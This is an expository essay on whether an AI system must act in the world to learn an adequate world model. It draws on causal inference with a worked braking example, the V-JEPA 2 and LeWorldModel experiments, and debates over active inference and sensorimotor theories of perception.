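# Whether learning an adequate world model requires an agent acting in the world

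## What a world model is, and four things that acting can mean

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model that predicts how the state of the world changes. A robot arm can use one to estimate where a block will stop after a push, and a driving system can use one to estimate where nearby cars will be in two seconds. Before artificial intelligence was a field, the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the human mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Control engineers have also long steered machines with equations that describe how those machines respond. Neural networks now learn such models from data, much of it video.

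Researchers disagree about whether a system can learn an adequate world model from recordings that other people made, or whether it has to act itself and observe the results. Some of the disagreement arises because "adequate" and "acting" can each mean several things.

"World model" has no settled meaning. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit models, which compute the next state and which a system can run forward step by step, from implicit ones, which are regularities spread through a large network with no separate part for the dynamics. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term for any learned representation that captures some of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Predicting change matters most to the question of whether an agent must act to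 learn a world model, because only a prediction of change can be right or wrong about what an action does.

### Predicting what comes next, and predicting what an action would do

Some world models predict how a video continues from the frames so far, without taking the current action into account. V-JEPA, which learns from video without action labels, is an example. Such a model averages over whatever the people in its recordings did, which, as Zhu points out, limits its use for planning. An action-conditioned world model predicts the next state from a state and a candidate action, so one can compare its predictions for gentle and hard braking.

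Giving a model the action as an extra input does not make its answers causal. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, distinguish P(Y = y | X = x), the probability that Y = y among cases where X happened to be x, from P(Y = y | do(X = x)), the probability that Y = y if everyone's X were set to x. Ice cream sales and violent crime both rise in hot weather, so high sales are a fair sign of high crime, but closing every ice cream shop would not change the crime rate.

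Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, sort such questions into three levels, which they call seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what we can infer about the present state from an observation. An example of a question about doing is whether the car will avoid an accident if I brake hard. An example of a question about imagining, asked after the drive, is whether the hard braking prevented the accident.

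A model trained on driving logs estimates the probability of the next state given the current state and the recorded action, which belongs to the level of seeing. Greater accuracy does not move the model up a level. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that even an exact joint model of actions and futures still yields the observational probability, and treats the conditions for interpreting that probability causally as a separate matter. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes a more basic failure, in which a model fits the records well while ignoring the action in its input. This can happen when the recorded drivers nearly always do the same thing in a given situation.

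### When a network has a world model

Whether a network contains a model of anything is a question about its internals, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose criteria that an experimenter can test. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. There is a world w (the living room), an observation function α (the camera), and a network whose early layers f₁ turn the camera's data into internal activations. The activations contain a world model if a simple function g can read off from them the same thing that a simple description φ of the world would give directly:

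φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Here φ(w) might be the robot's position on a floor plan. The simplicity of g matters because a complicated enough g could extract almost anything from almost any network. In practice, g is often a linear function or the value of a single neuron.

Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. The model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function can recover it from the raw input. Plain counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding such a map inside a language model doesn't by itself show that the network learned it. The model counts as "emergent" only if no simple function can recover it from the output, since the training task would otherwise have forced it to appear. It is "causal" if the network uses it, which an experimenter checks by altering it. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict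 the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. When researchers fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text.

Perfect prediction is not enough to meet this standard, since a lookup table can predict every position in tic-tac-toe without modelling the game. The criteria also cover only how a network represents a state. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to later work, so a network can pass all their tests and still predict the results of interventions wrongly.

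### Adequate for what

A model only has to capture the properties its purpose requires, as Zhu notes. A forecaster wants to know what will happen next if everyone keeps behaving as before. Someone with a causal question wants to know what would happen if a variable took another value, or what would have happened if it had done so in a past case. A planner, which is a procedure that searches candidate actions for those with the best-scoring predicted outcomes, needs a sound prediction for every action it compares, including those that people in the records rarely took. Planning is less demanding in one respect, because a planner that ranks the actions correctly will choose well even if its probabilities are off.

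Low prediction error guarantees none of this. In Zhu's extreme case, a model encodes every observation as the same constant, so it predicts the next encoding perfectly but is useless for any decision.

### A worked example: braking on a road that may be wet

A road is wet half the time, and the camera that films it cannot pick up the difference. The drivers can, and they adapt: they brake gently with probability 0.9 when the road is wet and 0.1 when it is dry, and otherwise they brake hard. On a wet road the car slides with probability 0.4 under gentle braking and 0.8 under hard braking. On a dry road the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.1. In 2,000 stops one would expect these numbers:

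| Road | Gentle stops | Slides | Hard stops | Slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 900 | 360 | 100 | 80 |
| Dry | 100 | 5 | 900 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 365 | 1,000 | 170 |

Hard braking doubles the risk of sliding on both wet and dry roads. But a passive viewer has only the bottom row, where cars slide in 36.5% of gentle stops and 17% of hard ones, so hard braking looks more than twice as safe.

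For the interventional figures, imagine that every car brakes the same way while the weather stays as it is. Half the stops then fall on a wet road whichever way the cars brake:

P(slide | do(gentle)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 22.5%

P(slide | do(hard)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%

The order reverses. Both calculations use the same four sliding probabilities and differ only in the weights. Nine in ten of the gentle stops on film took place on a wet road, but gentle braking does not make a road wet. Pearl and colleagues give the general rule, the adjustment formula:

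P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values of z

In this example z is the state of the road, and the formula needs a record of it, which the camera does not supply.

Wetness here is a confounder, an unrecorded cause of both an action and its apparent effect. More film would not help, because a million stops would give the same 36.5% with smaller error bars. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a paper on world models for robot manipulation, shows that an unseen state confounds the prediction only if it also influences the action. If the drivers, like the camera, had been unable to see the wetness and had braked without regard to it, simple counting would have given 22.5% and 45%.

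Similar gaps occur in real recordings. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) discusses drone footage of motorways, which captures the positions and speeds of cars but misses the tail lights the drivers were reacting to. Bareinboim and colleagues also construct a medical case in which doctors reserve one treatment for the oldest fifth of patients, none of whom would recover on either treatment. The records therefore show no recoveries under that treatment, even though it is the better one.

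How bad the passive figures are depends on how they are used. For a bystander who sees a car brake gently and has to bet on whether it will slide, 36.5% is the right probability as long as drivers keep their habits. But a planner that chose how to brake by picking the lower figure would always brake hard and slide in 45% of stops, while the drivers it learned from slid in just under 27% of all their stops in the film. A network could satisfy every criterion of Li and colleagues, with each car's position and speed readable from its activations, and still lead a planner to make this mistake.

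Interventional figures can't answer some causal questions either. Suppose a car braked hard and slid, and its owner asks whether gentle braking would have prevented the slide. Of 200 cars, 90 would slide under hard braking and 45 under gentle braking. Those 45 might all be among the 90, or none of them might, so gentle braking would have prevented anywhere from half of the 90 slides to all of them. Yang and colleagues make the general point that records show how each action turns out on average, but not how often switching actions would have helped or harmed in the same situation.

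### Four senses of acting

One might conclude that the learner has to get into a car and try the brakes. That advice runs together four things, which can come apart in practice:

1. The data contain interventions by somebody.
2. The learner chooses the interventions.
3. The learner carries them out.
4. What the learner's acts bring about goes into its training.

A model might choose more tests on wet bends while people do the driving. A car's computer might press the pedal on a schedule that engineers drew up, which is carrying out actions without choosing them. The same computer might brake all day using a finished model, with none of the results used in training. A model can also learn from the consequences of its output without controlling a car, if its published slide warnings change how people drive and next year's training data include those drives. Results that return to training can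 correct the learner's predictions, or they can serve as a reward that makes successful acts more likely in future. The second use shapes what the system does as well as what it predicts.

In the braking example, somebody has to intervene, but it need not be the learner. Suppose that engineers toss a coin before each of 2,000 stops on the same road and brake gently on heads and hard on tails. About 500 gentle stops are on a wet road and produce 200 slides, and another 500 are on a dry road and produce 25, so the car slides in 22.5% of gentle stops. The hard stops produce 400 slides in the wet and 50 in the dry, or 45%. A learner given this file, which still doesn't record whether the road was wet, can get both interventional figures by counting. The learner did not choose how to brake, operate the brakes or affect the data. Pearl and colleagues make the same point about randomised experiments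 in general, which need no adjustment for unmeasured factors. Somebody does have to know that coin tosses determined the braking, because a file of ordinary driving would have the same columns.

The engineers' file is interventional data because it records what followed when someone intervened. It is also passive data because the learner had no influence on what was recorded. Much of the literature uses "passive" more narrowly, for video with no action labels, which makes it easy to overlook that a fixed archive can contain many experiments by other people. An experiment is also not always necessary. A moisture sensor beside the camera would have supplied the missing z for the adjustment formula, though establishing what recorded data can reveal in general requires theorems about the causal structure behind them.

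Acting for itself gives an agent an advantage in learning. An agent is, roughly, a system that selects actions because of the outcomes it expects from them, though stricter definitions exist. In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue that an agent learning from its own experience has access to the causes of its own actions, so no hidden factor can drive both its exploratory actions and their results. They present learning from one's own experience as sufficient to rule out such hidden factors, but not necessary. The first stage of training AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, used a fixed set of games by human masters, and because a Go board hides nothing, the program had access to everything the masters could see on it.

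The advantage disappears if the world model receives less information than the part of the system that chose the actions. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) concludes that such a model may fail when the system's behaviour changes, and that the model is unfit for planning. For example, a self-driving car might have a moisture sensor that its controller uses to brake as the drivers did, while its world model is trained only on camera images and pedal positions. The model will still put the chance of sliding at 36.5% for gentle stops and 17% for hard ones, even though the car did all the braking itself.

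The debate includes three views of what a learner needs. The computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that a system can learn much of how the world behaves by watching, and that it then needs data on actions and their results to build an action-conditioned model for planning. Proponents of active inference (a theory of the brain) and researchers who want machines to learn from their own experience hold that perception and learning depend on the learner's own action. Yoshua Bengio and his organisation LawZero propose a "Scientist AI" that would learn from a fixed record to explain and predict, without pursuing goals of its own.

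## LeCun's view that a model watches first and then learns what actions do

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun considers how machines can learn to represent the world, predict it and act in it "largely by observation". According to the abstract, he aims to build autonomous agents that reason and plan, with a predictive world model as one component. LeCun therefore accepts that a machine has to learn about actions at some point, but he holds that it can learn most of what it needs before its training includes any actions.

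LeCun argues for watching first partly because video is easier to find than records of action. In *V-JEPA 2*, a paper he co-wrote at Meta, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) point out that recordings of real-world interaction are scarce, which limits any method that learns from them alone. The internet holds a vast amount of video that shows how the world changes but doesn't record the actions taken. Planning also requires a model that predicts the effects of actions, so Assran and colleagues add a second stage of training on a small amount of robot data.

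LeCun proposes a design called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It turns images into lists of numbers, called representations, and predicts those instead of pixels. A model that draws the next frame has to predict the position of every blade of grass, whereas a JEPA can leave out such unpredictable details and keep, for example, the path of a moving object.

LeCun's recent work keeps the same priorities. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, place state estimation, which means summarising the current state of the world from noisy images, at the core of a world model. They regard unlabelled video as a powerful way to learn to do this.

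### The first stage: filling in hidden parts of videos

The training set for V-JEPA 2 contains more than a million hours of video, most of it from YouTube, and a million still images. The training software cuts each clip into small blocks, two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels across, and hides some of them. A network called the encoder, with up to a billion parameters, turns the visible blocks into representations. A smaller network, the predictor, receives these together with the positions of the hidden blocks and estimates the representations of the hidden blocks. Training minimises the error

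‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the whole clip, Δ marks the hidden positions, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. Ē, a copy of the encoder, processes the whole clip to produce the target. The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences.

To avoid Zhu's extreme case, in which every input gets the same representation, training never adjusts Ē to reduce the error. Instead, the weights of Ē are a slowly moving average of the encoder's weights. This works in practice, although Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) note in *LeWorldModel* that the theory behind it is still poorly understood.

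The hidden regions extend through the whole clip, so the network is trained to infer one part of a scene from its surroundings rather than to predict the rest of the clip from its opening frames.

To test what the encoder had learned, Assran and colleagues froze it and trained small classifiers on its output, using labelled examples. The best version reached 77.3% accuracy on Something-Something v2, a set of clips used to test motion recognition. They also tested whether a classifier could predict the action a cook would begin one second later. The correct answer was among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system.

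Most of the kitchen result comes from recognising the scene rather than from foresight. The encoder's output was already competitive on its own, and adding the predictor improved the result only slightly. Assran and colleagues conclude that the task mainly requires understanding what is going on, and requires much less forecasting. The task also concerns what people usually do next, which belongs to the level that Bareinboim and colleagues call seeing.

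Tests of intuitive physics give more direct evidence of what a model can learn by watching. The method comes from developmental psychology, where researchers show infants an impossible event and look for signs of surprise. For a model, surprise is the difference between what it predicted and what it is then shown. Garrido and colleagues (2025), again with LeCun, applied this method to video models and gave their conclusion in the paper's title, *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*.

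LeCun's case is strongest for this kind of knowledge. A ball that rolls behind a screen continues to exist whether a child, a robot or the wind set it moving. Unlike the braking figures in the wet-road example, that regularity doesn't depend on who acted or why, so a model can learn it from video and still rely on it when a robot intervenes. But a model whose prediction error rises when a ball vanishes may still be unable to predict where the ball would go if a gripper pushed it.

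### The second stage: adding actions

For the second stage, Assran and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and trained a new predictor with about 300 million parameters. They call the result V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"). The training data were 23,000 runs from Droid, a set of recordings of a table-top Franka Panda robot arm with a two-finger gripper. The team included both successful and failed runs, and ignored any information about the task, the reward or whether the run succeeded. The clips total less than 62 hours, or about one hour of robot data for every 16,000 hours of internet video.

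Each clip lasts four seconds and contains 16 frames. At every step the predictor receives three inputs:

- the encoder's representation of the current camera frame;
- the state of the robot's hand, as seven numbers for its position, its orientation and the opening of the gripper;
- the action, as seven numbers for the change in that state by the next frame.

From these inputs and those of earlier steps, it predicts the representation of the next frame. Training minimises the sum of two errors. The first, the teacher-forcing loss, supplies the real frames up to each step and measures the error one step ahead:

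L₁ = (1/15) Σ ‖ẑₖ₊₁ − zₖ₊₁‖₁, summed over k = 1 to 15

Here z is the representation of a real frame and ẑ is the prediction. The second, the rollout loss, supplies only the first frame and hand state, with two actions. The predictor has to reach the third frame by way of its own estimate of the second:

L₂ = ‖P(a₁, a₂; s₁, z₁) − z₃‖₁

In this formula, a is an action and s is the state of the hand. The rollout loss matters because a planner that looks several steps ahead feeds the model's predictions back into the model, so small errors build up.

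Assran and colleagues calculated each "action" in this data from how far the hand had moved between two frames, not from the command that moved it. If the arm had run into an obstacle, the data would show a small movement instead of a failed attempt at a large one. The model therefore learns how a scene looks after the hand has moved in a certain way. A separate low-level controller has to make the hand move that way.

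### Planning towards a picture

A person specifies a task by supplying a picture of the desired result. The encoder turns the picture into a representation z_g, and the planner searches for the action a that makes this distance as small as possible:

‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

The search uses the cross-entropy method. It draws 800 candidate actions at random, uses the model to predict the result of each, and keeps the ten whose predicted results come closest to the goal. It then draws new candidates from a distribution fitted to those ten and repeats the process, for ten rounds of refinement in all. The robot carries out the chosen action, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

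In the robot trials, the planner looked only one action ahead. It also limited each movement to about 13 centimetres to stay close to the training data, in which large movements are rare.

Assran and colleagues also examined one reaching task in which they knew the correct movement. The action the model scored best pointed in the right direction but was only about half as long as it should have been. Such an error does limited harm when the robot takes a new picture after every movement, because it can then move again.

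### The robot trials

The trials took place in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, and the team collected no training data there. The rooms and objects were therefore new to the model, but the arms were the same type as in the recordings. A single uncalibrated camera supplied the images. The team ran each task ten times in each laboratory, varying details such as the object's position and the arm's starting pose.

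The main comparison was with Octo, a model that imitates recorded behaviour without predicting outcomes. Octo's developers had trained it on more than a million robot recordings, and Assran and colleagues then trained it further on all of Droid. The success rates in the table are averages over the two laboratories.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
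| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

A second comparison, in one laboratory, used Cosmos, a video-generating model trained on 20 million hours of video. The team trained it further on Droid and gave it the same kind of planner. Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of attempts and grasped the box in 20%, the same grasping rate as V-JEPA 2-AC. It never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup in 80% of attempts and the box in 50%. However, Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action with 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800, so some of the difference may reflect a more thorough search rather than better predictions.

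All these rates are rough because there were so few attempts. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%. Oddly, the table shows V-JEPA 2-AC succeeding more often at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it. But chance could hardly explain the whole gap between V-JEPA 2-AC and Octo in handling the cup, because that gap appeared in both laboratories.

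For pick-and-place tasks, the team did part of the planning by supplying three goal pictures, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final place. The planner switched between them after a fixed number of steps. Assran and colleagues say the system is limited in planning over longer periods, because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. They also note that a picture is often an awkward way to state a goal, and that a user might prefer to use words.

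### Whose actions the model learned from

Assran and colleagues describe the Droid data as collected through teleoperation, meaning that a person steered the robot arm remotely. Because people made all the interventions, training V-JEPA 2-AC involved acting only in the first of the four senses. In the trials, its planner chose movements and a robot performed them, but none of the results went back into training.

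The recordings are passive data for the learner, so an unrecorded cause could mislead it, as the wet road did. For example, an operator might grip a box differently because it is heavy, but the camera can't record its weight. The trials were not designed to detect such errors. Their success suggests that such hidden causes matter little in moving a cup across a table, where the outcome depends mostly on the visible positions of the hand and the cup. Tasks that depend on weight or friction would be a harder test.

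One demonstration shows that the model responds to its action input. Assran and colleagues gave it the same sequence of arm movements twice, once with the gripper closed around a cup and once with it open, and converted the predicted representations back into images. In the images, the cup moved with the hand when the gripper was closed and stayed in place when it was open. The model therefore avoids the failure that *AnyGoal* describes, at least in the scene shown.

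The clearest argument for letting the robot act for itself comes from a problem with the camera. The model receives movements as coordinates measured from the robot's base, but the base is often out of view, so the model has to infer from the image which direction corresponds to, say, "forward". The team moved the camera around the table and had the arm make 200 random movements at each position. The model's estimate of the axes was rotated, and the rotation grew almost in proportion to the change in camera angle. For movements of about 5 centimetres, its error averaged 1.6 centimetres.

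Before the trials, people tried several camera positions by hand and kept the one that worked best. Assran and colleagues also describe an automatic method, which they did not use in the trials. The robot would make random movements, compare them with the movements the model inferred from the images, and calculate the rotation that corrects the difference. A few minutes of movement would show how the robot's camera is positioned relative to its arm, which other people's recordings could not show, though a person could also measure it. The robot would be acting to calibrate a finished model, which is a much smaller role than learning how the world works.

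### How much came from watching

Meta's *Introducing V-JEPA 2* credits natural video with the model's initial ability to understand and predict the physical world, and presents the robot data as a small addition. There were 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data, but that ratio does not measure how much each stage contributed. Without action data, V-JEPA 2 would have no input for a candidate action, so the planner could not run.

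An ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and measures how much performance drops, could settle the matter. One version would train the same action-conditioned predictor on an encoder trained only on the Droid images, then compare robot success rates with the two encoders. Another would keep the original encoder and reduce the 62 hours of robot data step by step. Assran and colleagues report neither for their robot tasks. Their ablations of the video stage measure how well the encoder supports classification, and getting better at classifying actions does not necessarily make a model better at grasping cups.

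Octo learned from far more robot data than V-JEPA 2-AC, and Cosmos learned from about 20 times as much video, yet both did worse. This suggests that neither the amount of action data nor the amount of video was decisive. The evidence is weak, though, because each baseline also differs from V-JEPA 2-AC in several other ways, and Octo has no planner.

Two successors from March 2026 come closer to an answer. LeCun is an author of both, though his company, AMI Labs, published neither. V-JEPA 2.1 improves the first stage. Mur-Labadia and colleagues found that the older encoder did poorly at recording where things are in an image. A linear classifier trained to outline objects from the encoder's representations scored 22.2 on a standard measure of overlap. They traced the weakness to the training error, which was computed only on the hidden blocks and so did not train the encoder to preserve local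 detail in the visible ones.

Extending the error to the visible blocks raised the outlining score to 33.8, but motion-recognition accuracy fell from 72.8% to 62.5%. Also applying the error at several layers of the encoder brought motion recognition back to 72.1%. With more images, a larger model and higher resolution, the final outlining score was 47.9. On real Franka arms, Mur-Labadia and colleagues report a 20% improvement in grasping success rate over V-JEPA 2-AC, which they attribute to the finer detail in the representations.

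The changes that define V-JEPA 2.1 are all in the training stage without actions. If the robot data stayed the same, the improvement in grasping means that V-JEPA 2-AC was limited partly by what it had learned from watching, and that learning more from watching made the same action data more useful. That is evidence for the order LeCun proposes, although the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new training error and how much from the larger model or the 142 million images that replaced the earlier one million.

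LeWorldModel takes the opposite approach and omits the first stage. Maes and colleagues train a small encoder and an action-conditioned predictor together, directly on recorded images and actions, with no rewards. The whole model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. Its training error is

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the error in predicting the next representation. The second pushes the overall distribution of representations towards a bell curve in every direction, which prevents them from all collapsing to the same point. The weight λ is 0.1.

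The most informative comparison is with DINO-WM, a world model whose encoder was trained on about 124 million images before any actions were introduced, then frozen. LeWorldModel did better at pushing a T-shaped block into place and at steering a two-jointed arm. DINO-WM did better at a simple navigation task between two rooms and slightly better at moving a cube in a three-dimensional scene. When both had the same computing budget for planning, LeWorldModel did better on the cube as well.

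So a model can plan competently in small simulated worlds without a separate stage of watching. One explanation Maes and colleagues offer for the cube result is that prior training may help more when the scene is visually richer. They also tested how well a linear function could recover the angle of the T-shaped block from each model's representations. The correlation with the true angle was 0.98 for DINO-WM and 0.90 for LeWorldModel, so training on the large image collection had taught DINO-WM's encoder something useful about objects the model would later push. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LeCun's first stage, because DINO-WM's encoder learned from still images and the two models also differ in size and design.

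LeWorldModel also passed a surprise test. Its prediction error rose significantly in all three environments when an object suddenly jumped to another place, while a sudden change of colour caused a smaller rise that was not statistically significant. The result shows that a model can learn physical continuity without a million hours of video, but it does not confirm Garrido and colleagues' claim about learning from video alone, because LeWorldModel's training data included actions.

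Omitting the first stage makes the model more dependent on the recorded actions. The recordings may come from skilled or exploratory behaviour, but they must cover the environment's dynamics well enough, which Maes and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest that training on large and varied video collections could reduce the need for such data in each new domain, which would restore the stage that LeWorldModel left out. They also suggest inferring actions from the images, so that fewer recordings would need action labels.

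## The view that a learner has to act, in active inference and in learning from experience

LeCun adds action late and in small amounts, but two other schools start with it. Active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain, treats perceiving and acting as two ways of reducing the same quantity. The other school comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Two of its leading researchers, David Silver and Richard Sutton, argue that AI systems should get most of their knowledge from the results of their own actions.

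### Free energy and two ways to lower it

Friston presented the theory in *The free-energy principle: a unified brain theory?* (2010), and Parr, Pezzulo and Friston wrote a textbook on it, *Active Inference* (2022). The theory starts from the fact that an animal can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. The animal can't observe those conditions directly, so it relies on its sensations, o, and a model that assigns probabilities to hidden states of the world, x, and to the sensations that each state produces. A sensation that is improbable under the model has high surprisal, −ln p(o), and according to the theory, living things keep their surprisal low.

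Surprisal is usually too hard to calculate, because the sum runs over every possible hidden state. The theory substitutes variational free energy, which is easier to compute and never smaller than the surprisal. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, define it in terms of q(x), the animal's current belief about the hidden state:

F = E[ln q(x) − ln p(o, x)], averaged over q

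The same quantity splits into two parts, as *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* sets out:

F = D[q(x) ‖ p(x | o)] − ln p(o)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The first part is therefore the error in the animal's belief, and the second is the surprisal.

Suppose a lizard's model gives a probability of 0.9 to being on a warm rock and 0.1 to being in a cold crevice, and its skin gives the right signal nine times in ten. Its skin now feels cold. The model's probability for that sensation was 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the surprisal is 1.71. If the lizard keeps its old belief, its free energy is 2.08. If it updates by Bayes' rule, it considers the rock and the crevice equally likely, and its free energy falls to 1.71. Changing its belief again can't lower this further, because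 the cold sensation has already happened. But the lizard can walk to a warm rock. Once its skin feels warm and it has updated its belief, its free energy is −ln 0.82, or 0.20.

The figure of 0.9 describes the conditions in which lizards live, so it represents a need as well as an expectation.

### Choosing an action by its expected free energy

Variational free energy concerns a sensation that has already arrived. To compare future actions, active inference uses the expected free energy, which for a single action a is

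G(a) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[D(Q(x | o, a) ‖ Q(x | a))]

Here Q represents the agent's predictions, and p̃(o) encodes its preferences by assigning high probabilities to the observations it wants. The first term is low when the action is likely to produce those observations. The second term subtracts the information gain, which is how much the agent expects the result to change its beliefs. The agent favours the action with the lowest G.

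A driver thinks the road is equally likely to be wet or dry, and has to choose between gentle and hard braking. As before, the probability of a slide under gentle braking is 0.4 on a wet road and 0.05 on a dry one, and under hard braking it is 0.8 on a wet road and 0.1 on a dry one. The table gives G for a driver who strongly prefers not to slide (p̃ = 0.9 for no slide) and for one who hardly minds (p̃ = 0.6).

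| Preference | Braking | Outcome term | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Gentle | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Strong | Hard | 1.09 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Mild | Gentle | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mild | Hard | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Hard braking is more informative because it distinguishes wet roads from dry ones more clearly. A driver in traffic would still brake gently, but on an empty test track, where a slide matters little, hard braking is the better choice under the same formula because it reveals what the road is like.

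To do this calculation, the agent already needs the probability of a slide under each action, which an action-conditioned world model supplies. It could start with vague guesses and improve them as it drives, but the formula doesn't require the improvement to come from its own driving. The agent could learn the probabilities just as well from the engineers' file of coin-toss braking.

### Whether free energy requires action

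According to active inference, living things stay alive by adjusting both their beliefs and their surroundings. Even if this describes every animal, it doesn't imply the stronger claim that a learner must act to acquire an adequate model.

The mathematics doesn't support the stronger claim. A program that received ten years of recorded readings from the lizard's skin couldn't walk anywhere, but it could still lower the free energy by improving its beliefs about where the lizard was and by adjusting its model until typical readings were no longer surprising. Engineers routinely train networks called variational autoencoders to minimise this quantity on fixed sets of images. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, which applies the theory to creatures and their habitats, likewise concludes that without preferences the minimum of free energy is a purely "epistemic fit",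 a match between the model and the causes of the sensations.

A low free energy also does not make a model adequate for planning. A program that fitted the film of the wet road would lower its free energy by adopting the film's misleading figures, and the result would not reveal the confounder.

Some proponents argue that the information term in expected free energy gives a learner a reason to act. They say a system that minimises free energy must expect to go on doing so, and will therefore choose actions with low expected free energy, which leads it to explore. Millidge and colleagues show that minimising free energy does not imply choosing actions with low expected free energy. They extend variational free energy to future observations in the way they consider most natural and call the result the free energy of the future. If the agent updates its beliefs exactly, this equals the outcome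 term in the table, so the driver on the test track would brake gently (0.60 against 0.69) and learn less about the road. Expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus the information gain, so the drive to explore comes from how expected free energy is defined.

Millidge and colleagues do not object to using expected free energy, but they derive the same information term from a different starting point, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it wants. They leave open whether the theory's older, continuous-time version could justify exploration. For now, curiosity is a sensible addition to the theory, and an agent without it could still minimise free energy.

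### The dark room

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith objects that if living things try to avoid surprise, they might be expected to sit in the dark, where nothing happens. Because such a life has little appeal, he argues that perception and action do more than reduce surprise. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a discussion of the textbook of the same name, quotes his objection.

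The standard reply is that surprise depends on what a creature expects. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, distinguish H[S], the long-run unpredictability of states, from H[S | m], the long-run surprise given a model m. In a dark room, the first is low, but the second is high under most animals' models. The lizard's crevice is monotonous, yet each cold sensation there has a surprisal of 1.71, compared with 0.20 for a warm one on the rock.

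This reply answers the objection but makes the theory less predictive, since we can't say what a creature will avoid until we specify what it expects. It also implies that the creature moves because of expectations supplied by evolution or earlier experience. A program without such expectations has no reason to leave the dark room or to stop watching videos, and a program that can revise its expectations could learn to expect the dark.

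### Markov blankets

Another argument from free energy to action starts from the boundary between a creature and its surroundings. The Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables that, once known, make everything else irrelevant to predicting it. If a computer logs the reading of an outdoor thermometer, the reading is the blanket of the log entry, because anyone who knows the reading learns nothing more about the entry from the weather. Active inference divides the blanket around a creature into sensory states, through which the world affects the creature, and active states, through which the creature affects the world. If every separate thing had such a blanket, acting would be part of existing as a separate thing, and no learner could only perceive.

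In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) dispute the inference from a statistical blanket to a real boundary. One of them, Baltieri (2021), writes on his site that the original "Pearl blankets" are tools for reasoning about a statistical model, while the free-energy literature seems to treat blankets as real boundaries of agents. The thermometer satisfies the statistical definition, but nobody would take it for an agent's boundary.

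Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that the distinction is useful but would replace the sharp division with a continuum. Another commentary, *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022), argues instead that the criticism should go further, because even blankets understood as real boundaries don't achieve what proponents want from them. Seth and colleagues' continuum allows that some blankets may be more than a modelling convenience, but it would take a further argument to conclude from this that a learner has to act.

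### Perceiving as knowing what movement changes

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë make a case that doesn't depend on free energy. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), they argue that seeing means exploring the world with a practical grasp of how sensations change as you move, rather than building a picture inside the head. They call these patterns of change sensorimotor contingencies. For example, the image of a wall expands as you walk towards it and shifts when you turn your eyes. Because the retina is curved, the image of a straight line also deforms differently from that of a curve as your eyes move. Hearing and touch follow other rules, which O'Regan and Noë say is why the senses feel different from one another.

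Mastering these rules amounts to having an action-conditioned world model in which the actions are movements of one's own eyes, head and body. V-JEPA 2-AC lacked part of such a model, so it misjudged directions when the camera moved.

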